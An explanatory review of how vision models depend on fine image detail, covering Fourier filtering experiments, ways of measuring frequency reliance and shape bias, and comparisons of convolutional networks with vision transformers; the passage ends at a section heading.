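# How architecture, pretraining scale and data change high-frequency reliance in vision models

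## What is high-frequency reliance in a vision model?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". High-frequency reliance is how much its correct answers depend on fine detail, such as hair, grain and sharp outlines, and sometimes patterns so small and faint that people miss them. A classifier that depends on such detail can fail when the detail changes, for instance when the picture is compressed again, even if a person sees no difference. The early evidence comes from convolutional networks, the standard design of the 2010s, trained on at most a million or so labelled photographs. Many current vision models have a different design, are far larger and learn from billions of web images.

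### Splitting an image by frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image, counted in cycles per image. One cycle is one light band plus one dark band, so ten evenly spaced pale fence posts against a dark hedge make a strong component at ten cycles per image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout of a scene and high frequencies carry its fine detail.

To sort a picture by frequency, researchers use the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a weighted sum of sinusoids, in the description that Fleet and Jepson (2005) give in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*. In two dimensions each sinusoid is a pattern of soft-edged stripes covering the whole image. Two whole numbers fix the pattern: *k*ₓ cycles from left to right and *k*ᵧ cycles from top to bottom. The pair (3, −4), an example in MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1*, gives slanting stripes with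 a frequency of √(3² + 4²) = 5 cycles per image. For an image *x* of *n* by *n* pixels, the weight on each pattern is

$$z(k_x,k_y)=\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}x(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(k_x a+k_y b)/n}$$

This weight, or coefficient, is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the stripes and its angle gives their position. The square of the size is the power at that frequency, and the sum of the power over a set of frequencies is their energy. The transform turns *n*² pixels into *n*² coefficients without losing information, so the inverse transform recovers the same picture.

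If the coefficients are on a grid with zero frequency (the average brightness) at the centre, a circle of radius *r* around the centre separates low frequencies from high ones. Setting every coefficient outside the circle to zero and applying the inverse transform gives the low-frequency part of the image. Setting the coefficients inside the circle to zero instead gives the high-frequency part. The two parts add up to the original image.

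In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the highest horizontal or vertical frequency is 112 cycles per image, because a cycle needs at least two pixels. The largest full disc on the frequency grid therefore has radius 112. (This example ignores the corners outside the disc, which hold finer diagonal patterns.) If *r* = 32, each cycle at the cutoff is seven pixels wide, and the high part contains everything finer than that. The low part holds (32/112)², or about 8%, of the coefficients in the disc.

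The low part, from 1 to 32, has a much larger share of the energy. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/*f*². The number of coefficients at frequency *f* grows in proportion to *f*, like the circumference of a circle, so the energy at *f* is proportional to *f* × 1/*f*² = 1/*f*, and the total from 1 up to *r* grows as ln *r*. The low part therefore has ln 32 / ln 112, or about 73%, of the energy, leaving out the constant term. Under this law, every octave (a doubling of frequency) has equal energy, which fits the finding, summarised by Brelstaff et al. (1995), that natural scenes hold roughly equal information per octave. Five of the 6.8 octaves between 1 and 112 are below 32, which gives the same share.

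The 1/*f*² assumption fits some kinds of photograph better than others. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* (Koch, Denzler and Redies, 2010) reports an average exponent of −2.03 for 208 photographs of natural scenes, almost exactly the assumed −2, but −2.75 for 179 photographs of household objects. With the steeper exponent, the low part would hold about 95% of the energy. The fits start at ten cycles per image, so applying either exponent below that is an extrapolation. Still, 73% is probably an underestimate for photographs. The high part contains most of the numbers but little of the energy, so it looks almost blank on a screen.

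### The experiment that started the discussion

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this split to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on ordinary images and then tested it on the two parts of test images separately. Their best-known figure shows eight test images split at *r* = 12. The network labelled each original and each high part correctly, though a person can barely make out anything in the high part. It mislabelled each low part, which to a person looks almost the same as the original.

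The figure shows eight selected images and gives no rate for the whole test set. The cut-off is also high for such a small image. With a maximum of 16 cycles per image, a radius of 12 keeps 56% of the disc's coefficients and, by the 1/*f*² rule, about 90% of the energy in the low part, so the network was failing on images that had lost little of their energy. A different team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, deleted frequencies from CIFAR-10 images one at a time and recorded the drop in the network's score for a class. On average, the lowest frequency mattered most. In the one image they show, however, deleting the most influential frequencies makes a barely visible change. Reliance on fine detail is therefore a matter of degree and varies from image to image.

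Wang and colleagues also looked at when a network learns coarse layout and fine detail. They trained one copy on true labels and another on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. With true labels, the network correctly classified about 40% of heavily blurred training images (*r* = 4) after one pass through the data. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing from those blurred images and needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. They interpret this to mean that coarse layout predicts true labels best, so learning it reduces the error fastest, and that the network uses fine detail later to gain the remaining accuracy.

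From this they drew a conclusion about generalisation, meaning accuracy on images outside the training set, and derived a trade-off between correctness and robustness. The conclusion about generalisation is that a dataset contains several signals that predict the label, and training rewards a network for using any of them, while people annotated the data using only the ones they can see. The trade-off arises when a person perceives only the low part of an image and the network's answer changes when the high part is removed. The low part is then an adversarial example, an altered image that looks unchanged to a person but misleads the model. No network of this kind can be both correct on that image and robust to alterations as large as the difference between the original and its low part. The logic is sound, but it assumes that people perceive only the low part, which is true only for some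 images and some radii.

The effect also appeared in larger photographs. With *r* = 128, an object detector's standard detection score was 35.6% on full images, 27.5% on the low-frequency part alone, and 10.7% on the high-frequency part alone.

### Why fine detail predicts labels on new images

Overfitting means learning quirks of individual training images that do not recur elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues, networks trained only on the high-frequency parts of images reached at least 93% accuracy on their training images. On ordinary test images, they scored 20% at *r* = 4 and between 9% and 13% at larger radii, where guessing gives 10%. Networks trained on the low-frequency parts scored 62% to 77%. This does not by itself show that learning from invisible detail is overfitting, because the test images were unfiltered as well as new, and the networks trained on high frequencies had not been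 trained on the low frequencies that dominate unfiltered images.

In a cleaner test, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, both trained and tested models on severely high-pass-filtered pictures from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The filtered pictures were so faint that the detail was invisible until the researchers rescaled the pixel values, yet accuracy on new images exceeded 50%. Memorising quirks of the training images cannot produce that result, so the high frequencies must contain information a model can learn. The result doesn't show how much an ordinary model uses that information when it has the whole picture. Coarse layout remains the stronger signal, since accuracy fell far more rapidly when Yin and colleagues removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

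Some of this predictive power comes from the objects, because fur, feathers and bark differ at small scales. Some comes from how the pictures were taken and compressed, which leaves traces in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that ImageNet classes correlate with JPEG compression settings, and that the topics of web captions correlate with camera settings. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

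They then strengthened the link by recompressing ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and tying one setting to each class with adjustable probability. They trained a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, on the result. As the link grew stronger, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same artificial link, whereas overfitting would have lowered both. A hidden cue like this works on new images as long as they come from the same source. The natural link in ImageNet is far weaker (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), so compression traces are probably a small part of what a normally trained model uses. Researchers who study adversarial examples call cues that predict well but break easily "non-robust features".

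### High-frequency, textured and imperceptible

Papers in this field often conflate high frequency, texture and imperceptibility. *Beyond Compression* (2026), for example, mentions reliance on texture and sensitivity to barely noticeable high-frequency patterns in the same sentence when summarising earlier work. High frequency is a property of the signal, and we can measure it with a Fourier transform. Texture is a property of the surface in the picture, a repeated pattern that may be fine like linen or coarse like a brick wall seen close up. Whether a pattern is imperceptible also depends on the viewer, the contrast and the viewing distance.

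An edge shows the difference. The outline of a black mug on a white table is a jump in brightness from one pixel to the next, and the transform needs high frequencies to build the jump, yet nobody would call it hidden. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, make the same point about human vision: people miss subtle differences at very high frequencies, which is what lets JPEG discard them, but are sensitive to edges. In the other direction, a wall that brightens by one percent from left to right varies at about the lowest frequency there is, and most people will not notice. Webster and Miyahara (1997) attribute the eye's weak response to low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells of the retina dampen one another. (Human contrast sensitivity peaks somewhere between these extremes.)

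Some camera traces may also be imperceptible cues that are not purely fine detail. When Stojnić and colleagues added blur to the training images, their network became less sensitive to traces of processing, such as compression, but hardly less sensitive to traces of the camera.

Texture is also distinct from high-frequency content. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of smoothing texture away. Gaussian blur, which averages every pixel with its neighbours, left 31% of the high-frequency energy and scored 0.66 on a measure of preserved shape, where the untouched picture scores 1. A bilateral filter, which largely spares outlines because it averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, left 49% of the energy and scored 0.80 for shape. Much of the high-frequency energy left by the bilateral filter presumably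 belongs to edges.

A model trained on a texture task does not necessarily rely on high frequencies. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell apart tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. Most of the accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies, which they attribute to shading and camera effects. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. This is also why shape bias, a score for whether a model follows shape or texture when the two conflict, cannot replace a measurement of frequency reliance.

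People may still see detail that they do not need for recognising an object. In *Feature-Filter* (2021), 50 participants labelled filtered versions of 30 ImageNet photographs. With 64% of the high-frequency content removed, they still named the object correctly 96.53% of the time, though they may well have noticed that the pictures looked soft.

### Architectures and kinds of training

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters, often three by three pixels, across the image. It stacks many layers of these filters, so later layers combine information from wider areas. A filter whose weights alternate sharply responds to fine detail, while a smooth one suppresses it. Wang and colleagues tested this by smoothing the first-layer filters of a trained network. Its accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6% under a standard adversarial attack but fell from 85.6% to 63.1% on clean images.

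A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels. Its first layer, the patch embedding, turns each square into a vector called a token. Self-attention then replaces each token with a weighted average over all the tokens, using weights computed from their contents, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first attention layer on. The patch embedding works on raw pixels, so it can detect fine patterns before this averaging, which might otherwise blur them.

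In a toy experiment, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars marked one class of face photographs with both a faint striped pattern of darkened rows and a clearly visible white square, then trained a two-layer vision transformer to separate the marked faces from unmarked ones. The model's attention fell on the striped area and missed the square until a bilateral filter removed the stripes. The comparison favored the stripes, which ran through nearly every patch, while the square touched at most four.

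Training methods differ in what they ask a model to match. In their comparison of 47 image models, both convolutional and transformer, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, sort them into three groups:

- **Supervised training** uses images with class labels, usually from ImageNet.
- **Contrastive image-text training** teaches a model to match images to their captions; CLIP and SigLIP are the main examples.
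- **Self-supervised training** uses images alone. DINO learns to give similar outputs for altered views of one picture. Masked image modelling has the model fill in hidden parts of a picture.

Wang and colleagues compared only convolutional networks, trained on small labelled datasets. Even among these, ResNet showed a weaker tendency to use high frequencies than the older networks they tried. Their comparison leaves open whether other architectures, larger-scale pretraining or more data change this reliance.

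## How is frequency reliance measured, and what does each measure miss?

Comparing architectures and training methods requires a measure that works on all of them. Researchers have several, which test different properties. Removing a frequency band tests reliance, meaning how much worse the model performs without it. Adding noise to a band tests sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the band does. Training a simple classifier on a frozen model's outputs tests encoding, meaning whether those outputs still contain information from the band.

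A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose an encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, outputs one number for the outline of an animal and one for the grain of its fur, and the final layer multiplies the fur number by zero. The encoder's output still contains information about the grain, but removing the grain from the picture doesn't change the model's answer.

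### Removing a band

The usual way to measure frequency reliance is to filter the test images and see how far accuracy falls. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2023) did this for several convolutional networks and two transformers on ImageNet. As the cut-off of a low-pass filter rose, accuracy climbed fastest between about 7 and 56 cycles per image and slowly after that. The paper concludes that the networks depend mainly on low and middle frequencies.

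One network in the study scored 73.2% with the cut-off at 125 cycles per image, 72.8% at 105 and only 53.1% at 45. The same architecture reached 70.6% when trained from scratch on images filtered at 45, so the missing detail was worth less than three points and most of the 20-point fall has some other cause. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations: the original network doesn't use all the coarse information available, or it performs badly when fine detail is absent. A sharp cut-off also leaves faint ripples beside edges, which ordinary photographs don't have. Filtering alone can't separate these explanations. Retraining makes the filtered images familiar, but it produces a different network, so it measures how much useful information the images contain rather than what the original network used.

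Filtering can also miss reliance. If coarse layout and fine detail point to the same label, a network that uses both may stay just as accurate when the detail is removed. Detail can also lower accuracy. As Zhang and colleagues let in more high frequencies, accuracy on barn spiders fell because the network began to label them as *Phalangium opilio*, a similar-looking arachnid. The network used the detail, but a test that measures reliance by the accuracy lost when detail is removed would give it a negative score.

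The size of the object matters too. When they enlarged and cropped a photograph of a spider, its accuracy curve shifted towards lower frequencies, since each leg now covered more of the image. A cut-off in cycles per image therefore means different things for a close-up and a distant view. (Searches for frequency shortcuts run the removal test the other way round, looking for a small set of frequencies that is enough for a class.)

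### Adding noise to a band

Yin and colleagues introduced the Fourier heatmap, which tests sensitivity to one frequency at a time. They take a striped pattern *U* of a single frequency and orientation, scale it so that its squared pixel values sum to 1, and add it to an image *X*:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The strength *v* is the same for every pattern, and *r* is randomly +1 or −1. The model's error rate over many test images sets the colour of point (*i*, *j*) on the frequency grid. A coarser version filters random noise to a frequency band and rescales it to a fixed strength. Critical band masking, which can also be used to test people, instead varies the strength of the noise to find the level at which recognition fails.

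Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on these maps. This may be partly because the added stripes have the same strength at every frequency, while the amplitude of natural images falls roughly as 1/*f*. Relative to the photograph's own content at each frequency, a stripe at 64 cycles per image is about sixteen times as strong as one at 4. The published ImageNet map also covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, so it stops at 31 of the 112 cycles per image in each direction and leaves out nearly three quarters of the range.

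Sensitivity to noise is also a poor guide to reliance, because a network can tolerate high-frequency noise and still need the high frequencies in the image. Yin and colleagues' maps show that training on noisy images made CIFAR-10 networks far less sensitive to high-frequency stripes. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 with similar noise, then tested it on images with the high frequencies removed. With a cut-off of 5 cycles per image, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 19.5%, hardly better than the 18.6% of an ordinarily trained network.

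Stripes and filtered noise also look nothing like the usual corruptions in photographs. Yin and colleagues found that training a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog made it more robust to low-frequency stripes but cut its accuracy on the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures frequency sensitivity without artificial noise. It gradually replaces one frequency band of a photograph with the same band from a photograph of a different class, leaving the other frequencies unchanged. The band's sensitivity is the total movement of the model's class score along this path, divided by the distance between the two versions of the band. Dividing low-band by high-band sensitivity gives a single number for each model, which was 3.28 / 2.06, or 1.59, for a fine-tuned CLIP model with a ResNet-50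 encoder.

Dividing by distance corrects for the small energy of the high band, which fixed-strength noise does not. But the result measures how much the model's response changes per unit of change in the image. Real photographs differ little in their high band in absolute terms, so a model can be very sensitive to that band by this measure even if those differences change its answer only slightly.

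### Gradients and attribution maps

The gradient of a model's error with respect to the image states, for each pixel, how quickly the error would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Krishnamachari and colleagues take the Fourier transform *F* of this gradient and add up its power in rings around zero frequency:

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{\rho(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{\rho(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

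Here *ρ*(*u*, *v*) is the distance from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number, so *P*ₖ is the share of the gradient's power at *k* cycles per image. They prove that transforming the pixel gradient gives the gradient with respect to the image's own Fourier coefficients. A large *P*ₖ therefore means that small changes at frequency *k* have a large effect on the error. One pass through the model covers every frequency, so this measure takes much less computation than a heatmap.

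Averaged over 1,000 images, the gradient's spectrum peaked at high frequencies for CIFAR-10 networks, at low frequencies for networks trained on photographs of house numbers, and at middle frequencies for most ImageNet networks. The researchers also added single-frequency noise to the CIFAR-10 and house-number images, and errors rose most at roughly the frequencies where the gradient was largest.

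Because *P*ₖ is a share, it does not measure the model's overall sensitivity. The rings also grow with *k*, so a gradient of white noise, which has equal power at every frequency, would give a *P*ₖ that rises steadily up to the edge of the disc. A peak at high frequencies should therefore be compared with that baseline.

A more serious problem is that the gradient describes only very small changes to the image. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a change can become before the gradient mispredicts an encoder's response by more than 10%, in size or direction. Across seven encoders, the median limit in random directions ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2, where a grey level is one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale used in image files. For six of the seven, the limit was smaller than the typical error introduced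 by rounding a pixel to a whole grey level, as ordinary image files do, which is 0.29.

The limit was still small when the changes were restricted to one frequency range. In three supervised networks, the median limit was between 0.07 and 0.40 grey levels in every range tested, from 1–4 cycles per image to above 64. The stripes in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet heatmap change a typical pixel by about ten grey levels or more. A gradient spectrum therefore describes the response to much smaller changes than a heatmap does, and their agreement on small images may not hold for other models.

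Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, is an extreme case where the gradient alone makes a network look far less sensitive than it is. At the strongest setting in this study, the training reduced the squared response predicted from the gradient by a factor of about 1,700. But for changes of about 37 grey levels, the actual squared response was 658 times the prediction.

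*The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (Garity, Fel and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of analysis to attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. Its score is the average frequency in the map's spectrum, weighted by energy. Across more than 150 models, this score fell as ImageNet accuracy rose.

The score measures the frequency content of the attribution map, which can differ from the frequencies the model uses. Integrated Gradients, one of the three attribution methods used, multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel values. If a model responded only to average brightness, the method would return a copy of the photograph, including fine detail that the model ignores.

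Energy scores also discard phase, the position of each frequency's stripes. Garity and colleagues tested phase by swapping it between photographs and checking whether the model's label matched the photograph that supplied the phase. Better models matched it more often, but the best reached only about half of human performance.

### Probing a frozen model

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes typical use of a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests what a model encodes. It trains the probe on sixteen filtered images per class and tests it on new images with the same filter, across eleven datasets. When the images kept only frequencies of 32 cycles per image and above, a probe on the self-supervised model DINOv3 was 56.1% accurate, which is 65% of its accuracy on full images. A probe on CLIP was 36.7% accurate, or 49% of its accuracy on full images.

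DINOv3's outputs therefore contain fine detail that separates classes. The experiment does not show whether a classifier built on DINOv3 would use this detail if it also had the coarse layout. CLIP's lower score could mean that it discards the detail. But only the probe was trained on filtered images, so CLIP's encoder may instead respond erratically to images that have no coarse layout.

*Beyond Compression* instead uses a linear probe to predict, from the encoder's outputs, how much of the image's energy lies in each of twelve frequency bands. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true amounts. A low score does not mean that the information is gone, because a nonlinear probe might still recover it. A high score shows that the amount of energy in each band can be recovered, but not the image detail itself. For example, the encoder's outputs could indicate that a photograph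 is grainy without preserving the pattern of the grain.

### Shape bias

Many papers report shape bias instead of any of these. It comes from the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. The test images combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. If *n*ₛ is the number of images that the model labels by shape and *n*ₜ the number that it labels by texture, then

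$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Suppose a model's predictions for 1,200 such images match the shape in 480 cases, the texture in 320 and neither in 400. Its shape bias is 480 / 800, or 60%. A second model's predictions match the shape in 58 cases, the texture in 2 and neither in 1,140. Its shape bias is 58 / 60, or 97%, although it recognised the shape in fewer than 5% of the images, compared with 40% for the first model.

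Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise this objection and point out that the score can rise simply because a model has become worse at recognizing texture. Accuracy on these images is usually low. When they counted predictions over all the labels of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the predictions matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. When they restricted predictions to the test's own classes, as is customary, the matches rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. Computed from these averages, the shape bias of the same networks on the same images is 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

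People also struggle with the images. Among 88 participants, agreement on the class was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the strong shape bias usually reported for people may therefore reflect textures that are hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues propose showing pure shapes and pure textures in separate images and scoring each against the full list of labels.

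### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue and record how much accuracy remains, instead of making two cues conflict. They object that the texture in cue-conflict images also covers the background, which gives it more area than the shape, and that human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

The study used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape, the contours of individual parts. A bilateral filter weakens texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose a category from a written list. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. The models labelled the same images.

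The table gives the percentage of accuracy on the original images that each observer kept.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
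| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. EfficientNet stayed at 24% despite a modern training recipe, so better training does not always help.

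The photographs were easy ones, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the most confidence. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. The order is the same as with the easy photographs, but losing texture lowers accuracy more when a network has to tell similar classes apart. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied much more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

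The scoring rule explains part of the gap between people and the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues counted a model's answer only if its probability exceeded 0.5. When they took the most probable category instead, the ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36%.

The results also support the distinction between texture and high frequency. Shuffling reduced accuracy the most, even though it keeps all of the high-frequency energy by the study's measure. The bilateral filter removes about half of that energy but reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth. A network can evidently depend on small contours without depending much on surface pattern.

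These networks may still need high frequencies, because small contours depend on them and largely survive the filter. The measure also counts everything above 11 cycles per image as high frequency, which includes a good deal of mid-range structure. Shuffling adds artificial edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect a model by themselves, so some of the drop attributed to the loss of local shape may be due to these edges.

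### The frequency of the learned function

"Spectral bias" originally referred to the order in which a network learns the slow and fast parts of a function. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) use the term this way in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. In their main experiment, a six-layer network had to fit a curve made of ten sine waves. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger. The input was a single number, so "frequency" here refers to how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes, rather than to fine detail in an image.

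Image frequency and function frequency are independent. A model that outputs the strength of the finest checkerboard pattern in a picture uses the highest possible image frequency, but its output is linear in the input, so the function is as smooth as possible. A model that switches its answer every time the average brightness rises by one grey level has a very high function frequency but uses no image detail.

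Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured both in one experiment. They blurred the training labels of CIFAR-10 by an amount that depended on the image:

$$S(X)=\alpha\,\bigl(1+\sin(2\pi f\,\langle X,F_k\rangle)\bigr)$$

*F*ₖ is a striped pattern with image frequency *k*, and ⟨*X*, *F*ₖ⟩ measures how strongly the image *X* contains that pattern. The function frequency *f* sets how quickly the blurring rises and falls as that strength changes, and *α* sets its size. With *f* fixed, the networks picked up this artificial signal most readily when *k* was low but not zero. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest several causes, including the greater strength of low frequencies in natural images and the convolutional architecture, but do not decide between them.

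They also tracked the network's output along straight paths between pairs of images. On CIFAR-10, more accurate networks had higher function frequencies between images of different classes and lower ones between images of the same class. A high function frequency is therefore not a defect in itself, because a good classifier needs sharp boundaries between classes.

Papers on image frequency sometimes confuse it with the frequency of the function a network learns, which describes how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, filter images but cite Rahaman and colleagues for the claim that convolutional networks favour low frequencies and learn them first. The two kinds of frequency may be related, however. When Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) of the CLIP ResNet-50, its sensitivity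 to the high band of the image fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while its sensitivity to the low band fell only from 3.28 to 3.22. The trend was less regular with a deeper ResNet-101, and at one step the ratio of low-band to high-band sensitivity fell instead of rising.

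## Do vision transformers rely on high frequencies less than convolutional networks?

Several studies from 2021 and 2022 found that the vision transformers they tested, mostly plain ViTs, depended less on fine detail than the convolutional networks, mostly ResNets. But the models also differed in size, training images and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The gap in reliance on fine detail often shrinks when researchers match some of these factors.

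### Removing frequencies from the test images

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) compared several ResNets with two transformers, ViT-B/16 (base) and ViT-L/16 (large), on filtered test images with ImageNet classes. Both transformers use patches 16 pixels wide. The ResNets lost accuracy faster than the transformers as a low-pass filter removed more detail. One ResNet-50, pretrained on almost a billion Instagram photographs, scored 96.3% on the unfiltered images, against 89.3% for ViT-L/16. It stayed ahead under mild filtering but fell behind under strong filtering.

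High-pass filtering hurt the transformers most. The sentence reporting this result describes both transformers and convolutional networks as leaning towards low frequencies. "Low" is almost certainly a mistake for "high" in the case of convolutional networks, which the paper's introduction and conclusion both describe as leaning towards high frequencies.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, also found that low-pass filtering hurt ResNets far more than ViTs. They used publicly available models and did not match how they were trained. In another experiment, they blacked out either the labelled object or its background. With only the object visible, ViT-B/16 reached a normalised top-5 accuracy of 95.6% and ResNet-50 reached 89.7%. With only the background visible, they reached 31.6% and 18.7%.

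So the transformers did better whichever part of the picture was missing. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, found a similar advantage when they masked half of each image. ViT-L/16 kept 73% of its accuracy, while a large convolutional network kept 66%. Part of the transformers' advantage under low-pass filtering may therefore come from a general tolerance of incomplete pictures, which has little to do with frequency.

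### Adding stripes

Paul and Chen also used Fourier heatmaps to measure sensitivity to added stripes. They compared a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) to two much larger models, ViT-L/16 (305 million) and BiT, an enlarged ResNet (388 million). Both large models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million photographs. The table gives error rates, in percent, at three percentiles of the heatmap.

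| Model | 10th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 63.6 |
| BiT | 13.9 | 16.4 | 24.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 15.1 |

Going by the median, replacing the small ResNet with a large pretrained one closes about three quarters of the gap to the transformer. But these error rates are odd, because 7.6% is half of ViT-L/16's usual error on unaltered ImageNet photographs. It is safer to compare how much each model's error rises from its least to its most harmful frequencies. Between the 10th and 95th percentiles, error rises by 41.8 points for ResNet-50, 11.0 for BiT and 8.4 for ViT-L/16. By that measure, the large ResNet closes about 92% of the gap.

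Most of the apparent transformer advantage on these maps also appears in a convolutional network with similar size and pretraining. Size and pretraining changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The percentiles also combine all frequencies, although the ResNet-50's errors were worst at high frequencies.

### Filtering an attack

Convolutional networks look worse when tested with adversarial attacks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) computed a misleading alteration for each image, then applied only the low-frequency or high-frequency part of that alteration. The low-frequency part contained patterns of up to about 16 cycles per image, and the high-frequency part contained finer ones. The table gives accuracy in percent when the alteration, before filtering, could change each pixel by at most 2.6 grey levels.

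| Model | Unaltered images | Low-frequency attack | High-frequency attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on 940 million images | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |

The plain transformers were far more robust to the high-frequency attack, which makes fine changes to the image, but they were more vulnerable than several of the other models to the coarser changes of the low-frequency attack. Under the low-frequency attack, ViT-L/16 lost 29 points, while ConvNeXt-S, a modern convolutional network, lost only 6.

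Pretraining on 940 million images did not protect the ResNet-50 from high-frequency attacks, but BiT, which was also pretrained, did well on Paul and Chen's heatmap. The results may differ because BiT is about fifteen times larger than a ResNet-50. They may also differ because an attacker picks the worst pattern for each model, while the heatmap uses the same stripes for all of them.

The most informative comparison in the table is between ViT-B/16 and the ViT with a ResNet front end. Both have the same 12 transformer layers and the same pretraining data, but the second model takes features from a ResNet-50 instead of raw patches. Its accuracy is 8 points higher on unaltered images and 26 points lower under the high-frequency attack. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the convolutional layers at the front are a source of high-frequency sensitivity.

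In the table, the filter acts after the attack, so the high-frequency test is weaker for models whose attacks contain little high-frequency energy. For ConvNeXt-S, the reported accuracy under the unfiltered attack is identical to its accuracy under a stronger attack elsewhere in the paper. Its filtered results may also come from the stronger attack, which would exaggerate its weakness.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar split on three datasets of small images. They attacked the images, then applied a low-pass filter to both the attacked and original versions. With only low frequencies left, convolutional networks did about equally well on both versions, and a gap appeared as middle and high frequencies were restored. Three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, already showed a gap of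 10 to 20 points with low frequencies alone.

The same experiment included two adversarially trained convolutional networks, which also showed a gap at low and middle frequencies. Training alone can therefore give a convolutional network the pattern that Chen and colleagues associate with transformers.

### Less reliance or less ability?

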